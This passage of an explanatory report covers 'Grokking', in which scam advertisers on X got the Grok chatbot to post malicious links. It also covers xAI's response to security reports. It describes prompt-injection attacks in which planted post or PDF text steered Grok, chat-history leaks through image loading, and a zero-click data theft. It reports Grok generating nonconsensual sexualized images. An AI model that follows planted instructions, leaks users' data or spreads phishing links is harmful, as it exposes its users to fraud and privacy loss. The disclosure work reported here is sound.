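Guardio told The Hacker News that X had suspended some of the accounts, but did not specify which policies they had broken. X's rules prohibited adult ads and malware, so it could have suspended the accounts without noticing that they were also using Grok. A system that detects repetitive posting could also have caught them.

The scammers replaced suspended accounts with new ones, according to Make Tech Easier, which suggests that they accepted suspensions as routine. Grok's answers may also have stayed online after X suspended an advertiser, because Grok posted them from its own account. Nobody has reported whether X deleted them.

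### X's denial in December 2025

X's only known statement to the press about Grokking came more than three months after Tal's thread. The television station ABC7 Chicago alerted X to the scheme while preparing a consumer report dated 23 December 2025. According to Knowles, X replied only that it isn't true. Knowles paraphrased the reply, so neither X's exact wording nor the claim it was denying is public.

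If X meant that scammers had never used Grok in this way, its denial conflicts with the public replies that Tal documented in September. X may instead have been disputing Tal's statement to Knowles that the scammers had "manipulated Grok", because Grok had accurately repeated an address from the ad. It could also have meant that the technique no longer worked.

Knowles called the scam "new" and described it in the present tense, but did not report finding a recent example or testing Grok. Neither the report nor X's reply therefore establishes whether scammers were still using the technique in December. X's reply would have been much more informative if it had included a date for a fix or a demonstration for the station.

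### No announced fix

Neither X nor xAI is known to have announced a fix between September 2025 and December 2026, and no independent test of one has been published, so it is unclear whether the loophole still exists. X could have begun scanning the "From:" label, or xAI could have changed how Grok handles links, without saying so. Companies have some reason not to disclose changes to scam filters, since the details also help scammers look for ways around them.

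An outside researcher could fairly easily test whether the basic technique still works by promoting a video card that leads to a harmless new website, then asking Grok where the video came from. If Grok repeated the address as a clickable link, the technique would still work. If Grok left out the link, the researcher would need to repeat the test with different questions and ads before concluding that xAI had fixed the problem. The test would not show whether X now blocks addresses already known to be malicious, because the harmless site would not be on any blocklist.

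Landymore reported in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* that in early 2026 Grok stopped answering questions that free users asked in posts on X and replied only to Premium and Premium+ subscribers. This would have made Grokking somewhat harder, because viewers without a subscription could no longer prompt Grok to post a link under a scam ad.

Scammers who asked Grok the questions themselves would have needed a paid account, and a new one each time X suspended it. This would probably not have deterred people who were already paying for ads, especially as one subscriber could ask Grok about many ads. Landymore suggested that Musk might be cutting costs or trying to rein in the chatbot before SpaceX went public, and did not mention scams as a reason.

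### How xAI handled other security reports

xAI had received a warning about phishing links in Grok's answers well before Tal's report. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published several ways to attack Grok using material from strangers. As Rehberger, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, demonstrated, text in another user's post could make Grok ignore a request for a summary. A PDF could make it give false answers to one particular person while answering others correctly. In X's iPhone app, Grok could leak a user's earlier messages to an outside server. Grok would also display clickable links, which an attacker could use to send people to a phishing site.

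Rehberger reported all of this to xAI before publication and spent several weeks answering questions about how serious it was. xAI closed every issue as "Informational", a label companies generally use for reports of behavior they do not consider a flaw that needs fixing. It initially said it could not reproduce the iPhone leak. Rehberger's first demonstration later stopped working for unclear reasons, but a modified version worked on the first try with three volunteers. xAI closed that report too, saying the problem had no practical impact.

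A day or two after Rehberger's post attracted attention, xAI apparently changed its mind about part of what he had reported. Grok stopped including chat history and the username in its first request to an outside server for an image. But it still loaded images from outside servers, which Rehberger considered the root cause. The separate Grok app that xAI released for iPhones in January 2025 had the same weakness.

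These findings gave xAI about nine months' notice that strangers could use Grok to show people phishing links. They did not reveal the Grokking technique, which needed no planted instructions.

Rehberger inferred the partial fix from a change in Grok's behavior. If xAI made a similar change after Tal's report, outsiders might have noticed it only by repeating the attack, so the companies' later silence is weak evidence that they did nothing.

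In 2026, xAI was slow to deal with what looks like a more serious problem. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a leak of users' chats, which Ars Technica also covered. If a user asked Grok to summarize a malicious web page, an attacker could obtain the user's name, approximate location and prompts from that conversation, even if the user never clicked a link.

Adversa AI, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported the problem to xAI on 3 June. It also reported it through xAI's program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or timetable for a fix. Adversa AI followed up on 4 and 10 August and received no response. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day, leaving out the working attack text.

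SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) gives the same dates but appears to rely on Adversa AI for them. Adversa AI benefits from publicity about such attacks and promotes its product in its post. But its account is specific enough for xAI to dispute, and a demonstration that still works is stronger evidence than a complaint about unanswered emails.

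Given these two cases, xAI may also have been slow to act on Grokking, but two cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Rehberger and Adversa AI both went public after failing to get the response they wanted, while a report that xAI handled quickly might never have made the news.

### The image limits of January 2026

xAI was more open about its response to another kind of abuse. In late December 2025, Grok began producing large numbers of sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. According to Landymore, xAI first restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying users. In January it said that it had added measures to block requests for sexualized images of real people, as reported in The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), which carried a Reuters story.

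The images caused an international scandal, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February. SpaceX later warned in a regulatory filing that such inquiries could lead to lawsuits and loss of access to some markets. No comparable official investigation of Grokking has become public.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still available on Grok after xAI's public commitment. The January measures had not necessarily failed, because blocking new requests would not remove images that people had already made. An announcement about Grokking would also have needed checking, including whether old replies with malicious links were still online.

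### Other malicious ads and spam in 2026

X continued to have problems with malicious ads in 2026. The security company Jamf reported an ad for a fake app, and X removed it. But Grokking involved hundreds of accounts, and removing ads one at a time would not have changed how Grok answered questions about the next one.

X also campaigned publicly against chatbot spam that year. Measures against automated accounts could have made Grokking harder if the scammers used bots to question Grok. Such measures would not necessarily have affected Grok's replies, because X runs the Grok account itself and intends it to post automatically.

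In September, *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) described accounts that promoted pages on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Personalized replies and voice notes made it hard to tell whether a person or an AI system was running the accounts. These promoters relied on conversations with their targets, so their activity is not evidence that Grokking was continuing.
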